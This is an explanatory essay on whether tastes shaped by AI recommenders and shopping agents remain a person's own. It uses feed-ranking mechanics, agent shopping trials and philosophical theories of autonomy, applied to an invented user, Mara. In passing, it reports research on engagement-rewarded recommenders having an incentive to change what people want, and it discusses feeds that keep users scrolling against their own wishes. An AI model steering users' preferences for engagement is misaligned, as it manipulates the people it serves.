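# Delegating choices to AI recommenders and whether a person's preferences remain their own

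## How recommenders and AI agents take over parts of a choice

A recommender system is software that selects and ranks items for a user, usually by predicting how the user will respond. Such systems produce video feeds, product suggestions in online shops and the order of profiles in dating apps. An AI agent is an AI system that acts for a person, for example by buying or booking things. It is usually built on a language model, a program that reads and writes ordinary language. People who rely on a recommender or an agent delegate, meaning they let it carry out part or all of a choice. The person the software chooses for is called the principal.

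People delegated choices before there was software. *Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026) lists guidebooks, restaurant ratings and friends' advice among the things that already steer where people stay, eat and work, and whom they date. Recommender systems and agents go further by making thousands of small selections for the same person over years, with the person's response to each selection helping to determine the next. The philosophical worry is about autonomy, which means governing one's own life. Someone who has lived with another party's selections for long enough may no longer have preferences that are their own in the sense autonomy requires.

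Mara, an invented person, lets an AI assistant pick her music, buy her clothes, and draw up shortlists of people to date and job openings. After two years she likes what it picks, but that alone doesn't favour any one explanation. The assistant's predictions of her taste may have become accurate, her taste may have drifted towards whatever the assistant supplies, or she may have stopped comparing its picks with anything else.

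### The steps of a choice

Making a choice involves noticing a need, finding options, setting criteria, comparing the options, deciding, acting, and later judging the result. When Mara still bought her own coats, she noticed the cold at the bus stop, looked through three shops, settled on "warm, under $200, not black", tried on a few, picked one and paid. By February she knew whether it was a good coat. The steps don't always happen in this order, since people often discover their criteria by looking at the options.

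Software can take over these steps in different combinations. Four are common:

| Level of delegation | What the software does | What the person still does |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked feed | Finds options, applies its own ranking criteria, compares; often supplies the occasion too, by starting the next item | Watches or skips, buys or passes on, judges the result |
| Shortlist | Finds options and narrows them to a few | Notices the need, sets at least some criteria, compares the last few, decides, acts, judges |
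| Proposal awaiting approval | Finds, compares, picks one option and prepares the action | Notices the need, sets at least some criteria, says yes or no, judges |
| Agent acting alone | Everything from finding to acting, and sometimes noticing the need | Gives instructions beforehand, judges the result |

*Who Are We Recommending To?* (Abdollahpouri, Kretschman and colleagues, 2026), a position paper from researchers at Spotify, describes a similar spectrum, from human-led choices, through a hybrid zone in which an agent curates a shortlist, to agent-led choices. A proposal awaiting approval deserves its own row because the person sees one option instead of a shortlist of several. Changing one setting can be enough to move from approving proposals to full delegation. For example, users of Jobply's *Find Better Jobs and Complete Applications Faster*, a browser extension that fills in job applications,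 can review every answer before submitting or turn on automatic submission.

Whose preference a choice expresses probably depends more on who sets the criteria than on who takes the last step, such as paying. The table sorts the levels by the last step, so its ordering can mislead. Mara can skip any song in a music feed, but the platform sets the criteria that rank the songs. An agent that reorders her usual printer paper acts alone, but uses only her criteria.

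Delegating the search also matters, because the person seldom learns what it left out. According to Marketplace's *AI agents are here to help with your online shopping* (2026), some retailers accept shopping agents while others, including Amazon, block them. An agent's "best coat under $200" may therefore be only the best coat sold by retailers that accept the agent.

### Inside a ranked feed

*How Platform Recommenders Work* (Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, 2022) divides building a feed into four stages. Moderation removes or flags items that break the platform's rules. Candidate generation cuts the remaining pool to about 500 items that might interest the user. Ranking scores each of these. Re-ranking then evaluates the items together, for instance to stop one creator from filling the whole screen.

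Recommenders exclude most items early, during candidate generation. The pool can contain billions of items, according to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Recommender Systems 101* (2025), so this stage has to rely on light computation without close analysis of each item. If it narrows one million items to 500, it discards 99.95 per cent of them before any careful scoring starts.

For the ranking stage, Thorburn and colleagues give a simplified formula, in which Pr stands for an estimated probability:

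Value = 1 × Pr(like) + 3 × Pr(comment) + 10 × Pr(share) + 4 × (expected viewing time) − 6 × Pr(fake account) − 7 × Pr(low-quality news) − 10 × Pr(clickbait)

Some invented numbers illustrate how the weights work. Suppose Mara would probably watch two music clips for the same length of time. The first has a 30 per cent chance of a like from her, 2 per cent of a comment and 1 per cent of a share, which adds 0.30 + 0.06 + 0.10 = 0.46 to its score. The second has a 10 per cent chance of a like, 5 per cent of a comment and 5 per cent of a share, which adds 0.10 + 0.15 + 0.50 = 0.75. The second clip ranks higher although she is only a third as likely to like it. If the platform also estimates a 5 per cent chance that the second clip is clickbait, the clip loses 0.50 and drops below the first. The platform sets the weights without Mara's input.

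According to Brown, who draws on the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, a typical system estimates these probabilities mostly from how similar users responded to similar posts. It judges similarity between users more by their past behaviour than by age or location. xAI's *X For You Feed Algorithm*, the published code for the main feed of the social network X, still takes this approach. It uses a model to predict the probability of each kind of engagement with a post, then adds up the weighted predictions. In a walkthrough of that code, nisalrenuja (2026) dates a major update to 15 May 2026.

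The simplified formula doesn't measure whether Mara would be glad the next morning to have watched; it uses her behaviour as a proxy. A preference inferred from behaviour, such as clicks or purchases, is called a revealed preference, and one that a person reports when asked is called a stated preference. Brown illustrates how unreliable behaviour can be as a guide to preference with the example of someone who scrolls past one video and stays on the next for twelve seconds. The viewer may enjoy such videos and want more of them. But the video may also have caught the eye of someone who has no preference between the two, or who thinks it a waste of time and would rather have the one they skipped or something else entirely. The viewer may also have been hate-watching, or not watching at all because a spouse was talking.

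A real platform has many views to go on, and with enough data it could distinguish some of the possible reasons a person watched a video. Conversations with a spouse, for example, don't keep coinciding with one kind of video. But someone who watches one kind every night and always regrets it can leave much the same viewing record as someone who enjoys it, however long the record gets. Researchers have also used formal models to study the possibility that a system rewarded for engagement has an incentive to change what people want.

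### How a language-model agent differs

A person can tell an agent what they want. Abdollahpouri and colleagues give the example of a shopper who asks for the best wireless earbuds under $250 that work well with an iPhone. A feed that learns only from clicks cannot take explicit constraints like the price limit and iPhone compatibility as input. An agent can also keep a memory across conversations and combine it with past interactions and inferred preferences. The job site Indeed says its assistant, Career Scout, bases its guidance on the user's profile, chat messages, and behavior on the site.

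This looks like an improvement for anyone whose behaviour differs from their considered wishes. Mara can write "I want to spend less on clothes" and an agent can treat that as a limit, even though her browsing history might suggest the opposite. Brown thinks that a recommender designed to respect such wishes would almost certainly have to ask users about them directly.

But an instruction such as "a coat under $200" leaves open the cut, the colour and the maker. The agent fills in these details from Mara's stored profile or from the general tendencies of the language model, whose picks may differ from her own. Wahba (2026), in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test*, reports a trial in which the payment company Visa sent 22 agents on 15 shopping trips each to buy a television, a laptop and a hair appliance. Only 57 per cent of the trips ended in a suitable purchase or suggestion.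 Many agents misunderstood the shopper's preferences or failed to ask an obvious question, such as whether the television had to work for games.

After two years, much of the assistant's memory of Mara's taste in clothes consists of things it bought and she kept. This record is partly evidence of what she wants, but it also reflects what the assistant offered and contains little about the coats she never saw.

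### What people delegate in late 2026

OpenAI introduced a "Wallet" in November 2026 that lets agents pay by card within limits the customer sets, Wahba reports. X's "For You" feed, described earlier, ranks the posts users see. The dating app Grindr has launched Edge, a $120-a-month tier that evaluates how compatible two profiles are and recommends dates, according to Marketplace's *Dating apps are refocusing in hopes of regaining users* (2026). Career Scout recommends job openings and fills in application forms.

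People are far more willing to use AI to find and compare products than to let it buy them. NPR's *What to know before using AI agents for Black Friday shopping* (2026) cites a National Retail Federation figure that 59 per cent of US shoppers planned to use AI for their holiday shopping that weekend. Wahba reports that 54 per cent of adults have used AI for at least one shopping task, but only 23 per cent trust it to handle transactions. Landymore's *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (2026) reports that agents placed about $20 million in orders through the payment processor Stripe between Black Friday and Cyber Monday. Stripe had processed $40 billion in total payments over the same days a year earlier, so the agents' share was about 0.05 per cent. This excludes people who chose from an AI's shortlist and then paid themselves. Mara's use of AI for music and shortlists is ordinary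 for 2026, but she delegates much more than most people do by letting the assistant buy her clothes unaided.

### Which choices are safe to hand over

Abdollahpouri and colleagues propose that how safely a choice can be delegated depends on three features. The first is how well the person can specify the preference beforehand. "Nonstop, under $500, arriving before 6pm" is easy to specify, while a dress that feels right for a friend's wedding is not. The second is how well a machine can check the outcome. An agent can verify a battery's voltage but not that a novel will move its reader. The third is the stakes, including how easily the person can reverse the choice. Reordering printer paper does well on all three, and they rate it as fully delegable, while planning a honeymoon does badly on all three.

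The scheme is a heuristic with no data behind it, and its ratings are not entirely consistent. It rates a family health-insurance plan "medium–high" for delegation, although the same paper calls for human oversight of high-stakes choices like this one. Still, its results for Mara are fairly sensible. Partners and jobs are hard to specify and hard to check, and mistakes would be serious, so the scheme supports delegating little more than a shortlist, with Mara making the final choice.

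Music and clothes are harder cases. Abdollahpouri and colleagues rate the choice of what to watch tonight as low in stakes, and the stakes of choosing one song are surely lower. But at thirty songs a day, Mara has heard more than twenty thousand of the assistant's picks in two years, and over the whole series her taste in music is at stake. A test applied to one decision at a time doesn't measure those combined stakes.

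The test also assumes that the principal's preference stays the same while the agent tries to satisfy it. Abdollahpouri and colleagues themselves note that people construct some preferences through exposure to options, reflection or experience. If so, whoever selects the options helps construct those preferences. This also makes the outcome harder to check. The only way to check a music pick is to see whether Mara likes it, and she would like it just as much if her taste had changed to fit the picks.

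### What may have changed in Mara

Suppose Mara now wears mostly linen and listens mostly to ambient music, and two years ago she did neither. Several things could explain the change.

A preference ranks one option above another. If a user now wants ambient music more than the guitar bands she used to play, that is a preference shift. A belief is something she takes to be true. If she comes to believe from the assistant's product notes that linen lasts longer than cotton, her purchases will change, even though she still wants clothes that last. A habit is behaviour she repeats on cue without comparing options, such as playing the morning mix because it starts with her alarm. A value is a standard by which she judges her own preferences, such as thrift or loyalty to local musicians. Values often show up as second-order desires, which are desires about one's own desires, such as wanting not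 to want another hour of videos.

Rough tests can separate some of these. If Mara goes back to cotton on learning that the claim about linen was false, a belief had changed. If she stops playing ambient music once she has to choose each morning's music herself, it was mostly habit. An experiment by the economists Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, cited by Brown, suggests that habits and wants can conflict on a large scale. When participants were offered limits on their phone use that they could not easily override, 78 per cent set binding ones without being paid to and kept using them into the final weeks. Those participants had been using their phones more than they wanted to. Screen time fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent, over twelve weeks.

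Philosophers divide the possible damage to autonomy into damage to competence and damage to authenticity. Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025), in *Autonomy by Design*, describe competence as the psychological capacities behind practical reasoning, such as memory, planning and self-control. In making a choice, competence is the ability to form, compare and act on one's preferences. Authenticity requires that the motives and values that drive a person are their own. Del Valle and Lara (2023), in *AI‑powered recommender systems and the preservation of personal autonomy*, apply both concepts to recommender systems.

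A person can lose the skill to choose well, or come to have preferences that an assistant created, and either can happen without the other. Mara may no longer be able to tell a good seam from a bad one, even though her taste in clothes hasn't changed. Or she may be an articulate and discerning judge of ambient music who loves it only because of the assistant. Taking the assistant away for a month would reveal the lost skill, but it might reveal nothing about her love of ambient music, which could continue without the assistant.

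Buijsman and colleagues collect evidence on both. For competence, they cite an experiment by Darvishi and colleagues in which students reviewed each other's work with the help of AI prompts. When the researchers removed the prompts, the students' comments became shorter and more generic. Buijsman and colleagues read this as a sign of dependence. The study did not follow the students over the long term, so it does not show that they lost a skill. For authenticity, they cite Jakesch and colleagues, who had people use a writing assistant biased to one side to write about whether social media is good for society. Afterwards, the writers' own opinions leaned towards the assistant's side. Only 10 per cent noticed the bias when it matched their existing view, and 30 per cent noticed it when it contradicted that view. An opinion about social media is closer to a belief than to a preference, so the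 experiment provides little direct evidence about Mara's taste, but it does show that people can fail to notice an influence on what they think.

Buijsman and colleagues acknowledge that philosophers disagree about what makes a change in someone's values authentic. They propose that, at a minimum, the person must be able to become aware of the change, because otherwise the person cannot judge whether it fits who they are. They also consider inauthentic values a more serious problem than lost skills, because lost skills are easier to detect and sometimes return once the software is gone.

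Outside influence alone does not make a preference inauthentic. Brown describes how the BBC journalist Ellie House realised that she was bisexual after Netflix kept recommending series with lesbian and bisexual characters and Spotify suggested a playlist it described as "sapphic". The recommendations led her to question her sexuality, and she worked out the answer herself. Mara might have come to like ambient music through similar reflection, or without asking herself anything.

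## Philosophical tests of a preference: endorsement and history

Mara never reflected on her new taste, and whether that matters depends on what makes a preference a person's own. Most philosophers who address this question defend one of two kinds of theory. In procedural theories, a preference is a person's own if it passes a test of reflection, regardless of what the preference is for. In historical theories, it must also have formed in an acceptable way. Neither kind requires good taste, so Mara could be fully autonomous even if her taste in music were bad.

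### Wanting to want something

The modern debate starts with "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person", a 1971 essay by the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt. Frankfurt distinguished first-order desires, such as wanting a cigarette, from second-order desires, such as wanting to be rid of the craving. He was most interested in second-order volitions, in which a person wants a particular desire to move her to act. Not every second-order desire is a volition. For example, a doctor who treats addicts might want to feel their craving to understand them, without wanting it to make him take the drug.

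Frankfurt compared three addicts who take the same drug. The unwilling addict wants both to take it and to refrain, and he sides with the desire to refrain. When he takes the drug anyway, the craving moves him against his will. The second addict has the same conflicting desires but doesn't care which one he acts on. Frankfurt called this addict a wanton, and thought that animals and small children were wantons too. The willing addict is glad to have his craving and would try to revive it if it faded.

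If the assistant created Mara's taste and she is happy with it, she resembles the willing addict. The moral philosopher Scanlon points out that the willing addict acts freely but lacks free will in Frankfurt's sense, because the desire he acts on only happens to be one he wants to act on. If the addict changed his mind, the craving would remain. So on Frankfurt's theory, a person can fully endorse a desire she cannot control.

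Frankfurt called taking a desire as one's own "identification". In his Stanford lectures, *Taking Ourselves Seriously*, Frankfurt (2005) described it as very ordinary. People find desires in themselves and usually accept them, sometimes gladly, sometimes "in weary resignation", and often without noticing. Occasionally they disown one. Frankfurt imagined having a sudden urge to kill his beloved son. He would not really want to kill him, and the urge would give him no reason to do it, not even a weak one outweighed by better reasons.

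If acceptance is the default, Mara's taste easily counts as hers, because it only has to meet no objection from her. Frankfurt also described a more demanding attitude, caring, in which a person wants to go on wanting something and takes steps to refresh the desire if it fades. People don't usually care in this way about a wish to flick away a crumb. They are willing to act on it but wouldn't mind losing it. Mara's taste for ambient music may be more like that wish. If the assistant moved her on to jazz next year and she didn't miss the old taste, it was hers only in the weak sense that she hadn't objected to it.

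### Why a second-order desire should have authority

Gary Watson raised the best-known objection in "Free Agency" (1975). A second-order desire is just another desire, and a person could be as indifferent to it as the wanton is to his cravings. If it needs the backing of a third-order desire, that one needs a fourth, and so on. Frankfurt had said a person could end the series by committing herself decisively to one of her desires, but Watson thought this was arbitrary.

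*Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction* (Peeters, 2016) sets out Frankfurt's replies. One compares deciding to stop reflecting on a desire with deciding to stop checking a sum. Someone who has added up a column twice and got the same total could check again, but stopping isn't arbitrary if she has no reason to expect a different result. Likewise, a person can stop reflecting once she endorses a desire wholeheartedly, meaning without reservation. Frankfurt later explained wholeheartedness as satisfaction, a state in which someone has no inclination to change how her desires are arranged.

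This stops the regress, but Rostbøll argues that it makes the free person look very much like the wanton. The worry is worse with recommenders, since a good one would leave its user with no inclination to change anything. Frankfurt partly anticipated this worry in "The Faintest Passion" (1992), where he required the contentment to come from the person's understanding of her own state. If Mara is content only because she hasn't noticed that her taste changed, she fails that version of the test. She seems to pass the less strict version in the Stanford lectures, where people identify with desires without noticing that they do.

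Requiring wholeheartedness also rules out mixed feelings, which is probably too strict. Edwina Barvosa-Carter objects, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy*, that people who inherit conflicting traditions, as many people of mixed race do, cannot avoid ambivalence. It would be odd to conclude that their preferences are not their own. Peeters cites David Velleman's argument about a patient of Freud's who both loved and hated his father. Velleman thought the man had made himself ill by disowning the hatred, which is roughly what Frankfurt advises ambivalent people to do.

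Watson himself proposed looking at a person's values, and he separated what she judges worth doing from what moves her to act. A squash player who is losing badly may want to hit his opponent in the face with the racquet while seeing nothing worthwhile in doing so. The desire is not his own in the sense that matters because his values don't support it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*, Watson explicitly sided with Plato, who wanted reason to govern appetite. A value judgement seems to represent a person better than a desire about a desire does, since it is her view of what is worth wanting.

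But people sometimes stand behind choices that go against their own judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) describes a woman who concludes that she has overriding reason to give up her child for adoption, yet cannot identify with doing so. If she keeps the child, it is hard to call that decision less her own. Watson later conceded that such cases exist.

His test is also of little use in matters of taste. Mara likes ambient music more than guitar music without thinking it is better. The test becomes useful when she holds a relevant value. If she believes in supporting local musicians and the assistant plays her none, her listening conflicts with that value however much she enjoys it.

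### Delegating on purpose

In the 1970s Gerald Dworkin proposed a similar hierarchy with an extra condition, which he called procedural independence. A person must identify with her desires, and the identification must not result from hypnosis, manipulation, subliminal influence or anything else that subverts her ability to reflect. He did not require substantive independence, which means making up one's mind without deferring to anybody. Requiring it would have excluded people who keep promises, follow a religion or stay loyal to their friends from counting as autonomous.

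Dworkin later weakened the theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*, he dropped the explicit requirement that a person identify with a desire and required only that they be able to ask whether they do. On this version, Mara doesn't lose her autonomy by leaving one taste unexamined, but she would lose some of it if two years of picks had left her unable to examine her tastes at all, for instance because she no longer knew enough other music for comparison.

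Since Dworkin did not require substantive independence, he could treat giving up a choice as a way of exercising autonomy. His example was Odysseus, who ordered his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore his later pleas so that he could hear the Sirens without steering onto the rocks. In *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988), Dworkin took the same view of someone who willingly accepts the discipline of a monastery or an army. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy supports this view by arguing that a person who follows someone else's advice must first judge that she should follow it, so she is still acting on her own authority. By this reasoning, Mara exercises her autonomy when she hands over the choice of her music, perhaps because she would rather spend her time on something other than reading reviews.

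The decision to delegate must also meet the independence condition, so what the provider told her matters. If the provider hid that clothing brands pay to appear in her results, she agreed to a different service from the one she got.

It also matters what Mara handed over. Odysseus knew what the song would do to him, gave up control for one short stretch of sea, and had already chosen his destination. Mara asked only for songs, and probably nobody told her that her taste in music might change. A patient who freely agrees to take a drug has not agreed to a personality change that the doctor failed to mention. So Mara can delegate autonomously and still end up with preferences that are not autonomous, although it would count in their favour if she had known her taste might change and could have ended the arrangement.

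Philosophers disagree about how much control over their own life a person can autonomously give up. Dworkin accepted that someone could autonomously choose a life of obeying orders, even as a slave. Many critics take this as a reason to reject purely procedural theories, and some of them hold that autonomy depends on who has power over whom. Mara's case is much milder because she can cancel the assistant in a minute, though relearning how to choose her own clothes would take longer.

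### Implanting the endorsement as well

If endorsement makes a desire one's own, a manipulator can make an implanted desire count as the victim's own by implanting the endorsement too. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a hypnotist who interferes with someone's second-order desires. The victim wants the thing, wants to want it, and feels no conflict. Frankfurt's test gives the same result for this person as for someone who developed the same desires over a lifetime.

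Alfred Mele compares two philosophers in *Autonomous Agents* (1995). Ann works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and enjoys nearly all of it. She came to value her work this much on her own. Beth is just as talented but cares about many other things and publishes less. Their dean wants Beth to produce more, so he hires brainwashers, who study Ann's values and give Beth matching ones without her knowledge. Beth now works as hard as Ann, and when she reflects on her new life, she fully approves of it.

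Ann and Beth are now alike by Frankfurt's test. Yet Mele held that Ann is autonomous with respect to these values and Beth is not. The brainwashers bypassed Beth's capacities to assess and revise her values, and left her with values she is practically unable to shed. Both facts matter. If a colleague had argued Beth into working harder, or if she had tried it for a term and liked it, she would have changed through her own judgement. If she had been able to shed the new values the next morning, they would have had much less hold over her.

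Frankfurt never accepted that a preference's history affects whether it is the person's own. In the Stanford lectures he argued that what counts is "our current effort to define and to manage ourselves", however we came to be this way. He added that causes outside our control, or even blind chance, could produce a will with no inner conflict, and that such a will would be free. In a 2002 reply to critics he accepted that a manipulator could give someone a whole new character and that she would then be responsible for acting on it.

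This is less absurd than it sounds, because some of the horror in Beth's case concerns what the dean did to her, which would be wrong whether or not the new values became hers. If, twenty years later, she has changed her mind about many other things and had plenty of chances to quit philosophy but still loves it, many people would say the love is her own, despite its origin. But they would say so because she has had time to reconsider it, which she had not had the morning after the brainwashing. The history of a preference seems to matter most when it is recent and the person has had little chance to revise the preference.

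Unlike Beth, whose values were rewritten overnight, Mara heard every song and could have skipped it. If she listened and judged that she liked what she heard, nothing bypassed her capacities, even though the assistant chose the songs. The claim that her capacities were bypassed would be stronger if repetition alone had made the music pleasant to her, or if it played only while she was working and she never really listened.

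### Learning where a preference came from

John Christman has developed the most detailed historical test. In "Autonomy and Personal History" (1991) he proposed that a desire is autonomous if the person did not resist its development when she attended to it, or would not have resisted had she attended. Her reflection must be minimally rational, free of self-deception, and free of influences that inhibit it. Cadelo (2024), in *The Power of Algorithms to Redefine Human Autonomy*, draws on the last condition when she argues that recommenders may undermine authenticity.

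In *The Politics of Persons* (2009), Christman moved to a test of alienation. On this test, a preference is a person's own if she would not be alienated from it after learning how it arose and thinking about it seriously, on various occasions and in various moods. Being alienated means both judging and feeling that the preference has no place in her life, and wanting to be rid of it. She doesn't have to be enthusiastic about the preference or actually carry out the reflection.

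The 2009 version deals well with a case that is difficult for the 1991 version. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a person might endorse a desire but not the way others forced her to develop it. For example, a pianist's parents might have made her practise for hours every day. She resisted as a child and still resents what they did, but she loves the piano. The 1991 test leaves it doubtful whether that love is her own, while the 2009 test counts it as hers because she is alienated from her parents' methods and not from the music.

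Beth's case is harder for Christman, because a thorough brainwasher would make sure that she didn't mind having been brainwashed. Christman can answer that her reflection counts only if nothing has distorted it, but then he has to say which influences distort reflection and which merely shape it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a significant challenge for historical theories in general, since it is very difficult to draw that line without already relying on an idea of what self-government is.

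Preferences can also go wrong without a manipulator. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster discussed the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The fox changes a belief, but Elster was interested in people whose wants shrink to fit what they can get. He called these wants adaptive preferences. People don't notice the change, which eases their frustration, mostly by making them think less of what they can't have. Elster contrasted this with deliberate character planning, in which a person knows what she is doing and why, as when someone who can't afford to travel sets out to develop a love of her own neighbourhood.

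He also needed to tell adaptation from learning, and proposed looking at what happens when circumstances change back. A woman raised in the country prefers it, then moves to a city and comes to prefer the city. If she would go back to preferring the country as soon as she had to live there again, her preference is following her situation. If she would miss the city, she has probably learned something about it.

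Mara's music doesn't quite fit this pattern. The fox ran down grapes he could see but couldn't have, whereas Mara rarely comes across guitar bands any more. Her clothes might fit it better. It would be sour grapes if her assistant couldn't buy from a shop she used to love, because the shop blocks shopping agents, and she gradually came to think its coats were overpriced anyway. The assistant would then treat her purchases elsewhere as evidence of what she likes. Cadelo describes a loop of this kind, in which choices made from a restricted set become the basis for new guesses about the user.

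One could at least try Elster's comparison. If Mara got her old range of music back for a few months and returned to guitar bands, her taste had been adapting to what she was offered. If she stayed with ambient music, that would be some evidence of learning, though a habit could last that long too.

### Nobody chose their upbringing

Historical theories also face a serious difficulty. Everyone's tastes and values go back to things they never chose, such as their parents, language, school and classmates. If a preference were a person's own only when they had autonomously chosen its causes, nobody would have preferences of their own. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a version of this the ab initio problem, in which a person's autonomy has to start from something she did not autonomously endorse.

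Mele's idea of bypassing gives him a partial answer. A toddler has no developed capacities for critical reflection, so her parents bypass nothing when they teach her to share. Beth had such capacities, and the brainwashers bypassed them. But the idea wrongly implies that the objection would not apply at all to a system that shaped a child's tastes before she could reflect on anything.

Christman's test works better for preferences formed in childhood because the person applies it as an adult, looking back. Someone who learned at school to love poetry can find out how the syllabus came about, who chose it and what it left out, and usually she will still love poetry. Indoctrination is different. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an education that takes away a person's ability to question her own attitudes, and suggests that her "programmers" would then be governing her. On this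 view, education is compatible with autonomy when it leaves people able to reject what it taught them.

Friends also shape taste without asking. A friend who drags Mara to concerts for two years may change what she listens to as much as any assistant could, and few people would call her taste inauthentic as a result. A defender of recommenders can fairly ask what the difference is, since both influence her. Friends can give their reasons when asked, and they usually like the person for something other than her listening hours. But these differences concern the relationship between them, and relationships play little part in Frankfurt's hierarchy or Mele's account of bypassing.

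The historical view is still useful despite the circularity problem. We can often tell, without first settling what self-government is, whether an influence left a person able to notice it, compare its results with other things and change course. These abilities come in degrees, so judgments about whether a desire is one's own probably should too, although philosophers tend to write as if it either is or isn't.

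A recommender's influence can be easier to trace than that of parents or friends. An assistant can log what it offered Mara, in what order, and what she did each time, whereas nobody can reconstruct how a childhood produced a taste for sad songs. It might be possible to actually run Christman's thought experiment with Mara by showing her the log and then asking her how she feels about ambient music.

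### Feeds and second-order desires

Brown builds his account of authenticity on Frankfurt's hierarchy. He uses the term "volitional alignment" for the match between what people want and what they want to want. His example is a lawyer who took up law to please her parents but truly wants to be a painter. She wants to be a lawyer enough to go to work every day, but she doesn't endorse that desire. Brown adds a second dimension, self-understanding, because people can't follow their deeper desires without knowing what those desires are.

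Brown argues against current feeds on the grounds that behaviour is an unreliable guide to preference. A feed that ranks items by behaviour can't track what its users want to want, so he concludes that it produces misalignment by design.

The last step needs more support, because a system that can't detect second-order desires will frustrate them only where they differ from what people do, and most people have no second-order desire about most of the songs they hear. The best evidence of conflict that Brown cites is the phone-limit experiment by Allcott and colleagues, described earlier. It concerns how much time people spend on their phones and provides little evidence about which items they would rather see. His argument is therefore strong as a criticism of feeds that keep people scrolling, but weaker as an account of what happens to their taste.

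Brown proposes to address misalignment by giving users more control. He discusses surveys, a market in alternative ranking services that users could plug into their accounts, and recommenders that people can talk to. Many users don't use the controls they already have, but Brown replies that this finding covers only existing controls, such as buttons for seeing fewer posts of a certain kind. His reply is fair, but it doesn't show that people would use better ones. Asking people what they want is also difficult because they construct some preferences only when asked.

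Brown is more hopeful about self-understanding, as in the case of the journalist Ellie House. The philosopher Casey Doyle has objected that people who let algorithms tell them about their own minds give up responsibility for making up their minds. Brown answers that the objection applies only to pure deference, whereas House treated the recommendations as a prompt for her own thinking.

A stronger objection is that the prompt may be false, as in Brown's own example of Farah. Farah thinks of herself as a progressive Muslim, but her feed keeps showing her content aimed at conservative Muslim women. She concludes that she must be behaving like a conservative, and cuts down contact with her relatives. But the feed may have selected the content because of where she lives, in which case she is trying to overcome a tendency she doesn't have. Brown therefore wants recommenders to explain what they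 mean by "similar users", and in particular whether those users are similar in behaviour or location. He grants that the most sophisticated systems are still hard to explain.

User control can also conflict with self-discovery. If House had told every service exactly what to play, she would never have come across the playlist that made her think. Brown suggests controls that reveal the comparison, such as one that tells a user she often engages with content popular in a certain group and asks whether she wants more of it.

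Brown's account does not address what worries Mara's friends most, that the assistant may have shaped both her taste and her approval of it. Under his account, she would still be perfectly aligned. Brown says that his account is minimal and leaves out other dimensions of authenticity, so this is a gap rather than a mistake, but Mele criticized Frankfurt on this same point.

### Decisions made with an algorithm's help

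Karlan (2024) focuses on single decisions in *Authenticity in algorithm-aided decision-making*. He borrows the philosopher David Brink's definition, under which people are authentic when they act on ideals that they reflectively and sincerely accept at the time. Authenticity in this sense differs from autonomy, because a person can freely decide to go against her own values or be forced to act in line with them.

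Karlan's main example is Hallie, a hiring manager with over 250 applications for one job. She wants to find a good candidate and to be fair to everyone who applied. She uses software to cut the pile to fifteen, interviews six people and hires someone who does well. But the software has probably favoured some groups over others, so Hallie has broken her commitment to fairness without knowing it. When she asks the company how the filter works, it says this is a business secret. A human assistant with the same bias could at least have given his reasons, and she could have overruled him.

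He thinks this is likely when the decision is complex, the algorithm does a moderate share of the work, its operation is opaque, and the user knows little about it. He recommends using algorithms sparingly in important matters, preferring models that people can interpret, and teaching people how such systems tend to go wrong. He does not treat authenticity as an overriding value. For example, he thinks nobody should care whether a driver's decision was authentic if software stops the car from hitting a pedestrian.

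The best reply to Karlan uses evidence he cites himself. In studies that sent out identical résumés, those with white-sounding, male names got more callbacks. If Hallie had read all 250 applications herself late at night, she might have been just as unfair, and just as unaware of it. So the claim that algorithms make decisions less authentic needs a comparison with what the same person would have done alone, and Karlan doesn't give one.

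Karlan also stretches the word "inauthentic". In another of his cases, a doctor named Dahlia has an unconscious patient and cannot reach the family, so she relies on software that predicts what such patients want. The prediction turns out to be wrong. Karlan counts her decision as inauthentic because she was committed to respecting the patient's wishes but failed to, and he points to the regret she would reasonably feel. But Dahlia acted on her values with bad information, and regret does not make her decision inauthentic. A careful driver who hits a child through no fault of his own also feels terrible regret, and nobody would say that he had been untrue to himself.

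Karlan sees a version of this problem in ordinary web searches. Georgia, a philosophy student, is deciding whether to leave for law school and wants to read a representative range of views first. In one version, a group of law schools has secretly paid for articles favouring law school to rank higher. In the other, the search engine shows her the same articles because it predicts she will find them useful. Karlan wants to say that something is wrong only in the paid version, but her commitment to reading a representative range goes unmet in both, so his definition doesn't separate them. The difference seems to be that somebody is steering her in the paid version, which is closer to Dworkin's concern with independence. Karlan does establish that people who rely on opaque systems often can't tell whether their choices serve their values. This is worrying, though it doesn't show that the choices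 are often inauthentic.

Near the end of his paper, Karlan raises a possibility that is more troubling for Mara than any of these cases. He focuses on explicit values and says little about choices that involve none, such as chocolate or vanilla ice cream. But someone who relies on an algorithm in some area for long enough might stop having values of her own there. Perhaps she would then value only the algorithm in that area. Karlan presents this as an extreme case and offers no evidence that it happens.

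### Mara's music, coats and shortlists

For Mara's taste in ambient music, the tests come out as follows.

| Test | The taste is hers if | A fact that would change the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsement (Frankfurt) | She accepts wanting this music, even without much thought | She wishes she still wanted the music she used to play |
| Values (Watson) | Her listening fits what she thinks worthwhile | She believes in supporting local musicians and hears none |
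| Procedural independence (Dworkin) | She can still question the taste, and nobody manipulated her into it | The provider hid that record labels pay for placement |
| No bypassing (Mele) | She judged the music as she heard it, or could now drop it | It became fixed through repetition she never attended to |
| No alienation (Christman) | She would stand by it after learning how it arose | The log shows the assistant phasing out bands she was still enjoying, and the taste now feels foreign to her |
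| Adaptation (Elster) | She would keep it with a full range of music available | She goes back to guitar bands soon after they return to her feed |

She currently passes Frankfurt's test easily, and she probably passes Mele's. Watson's test barely applies unless she has a view about what music is worth supporting. The other three depend on facts that she doesn't know and can't infer from her own contentment.

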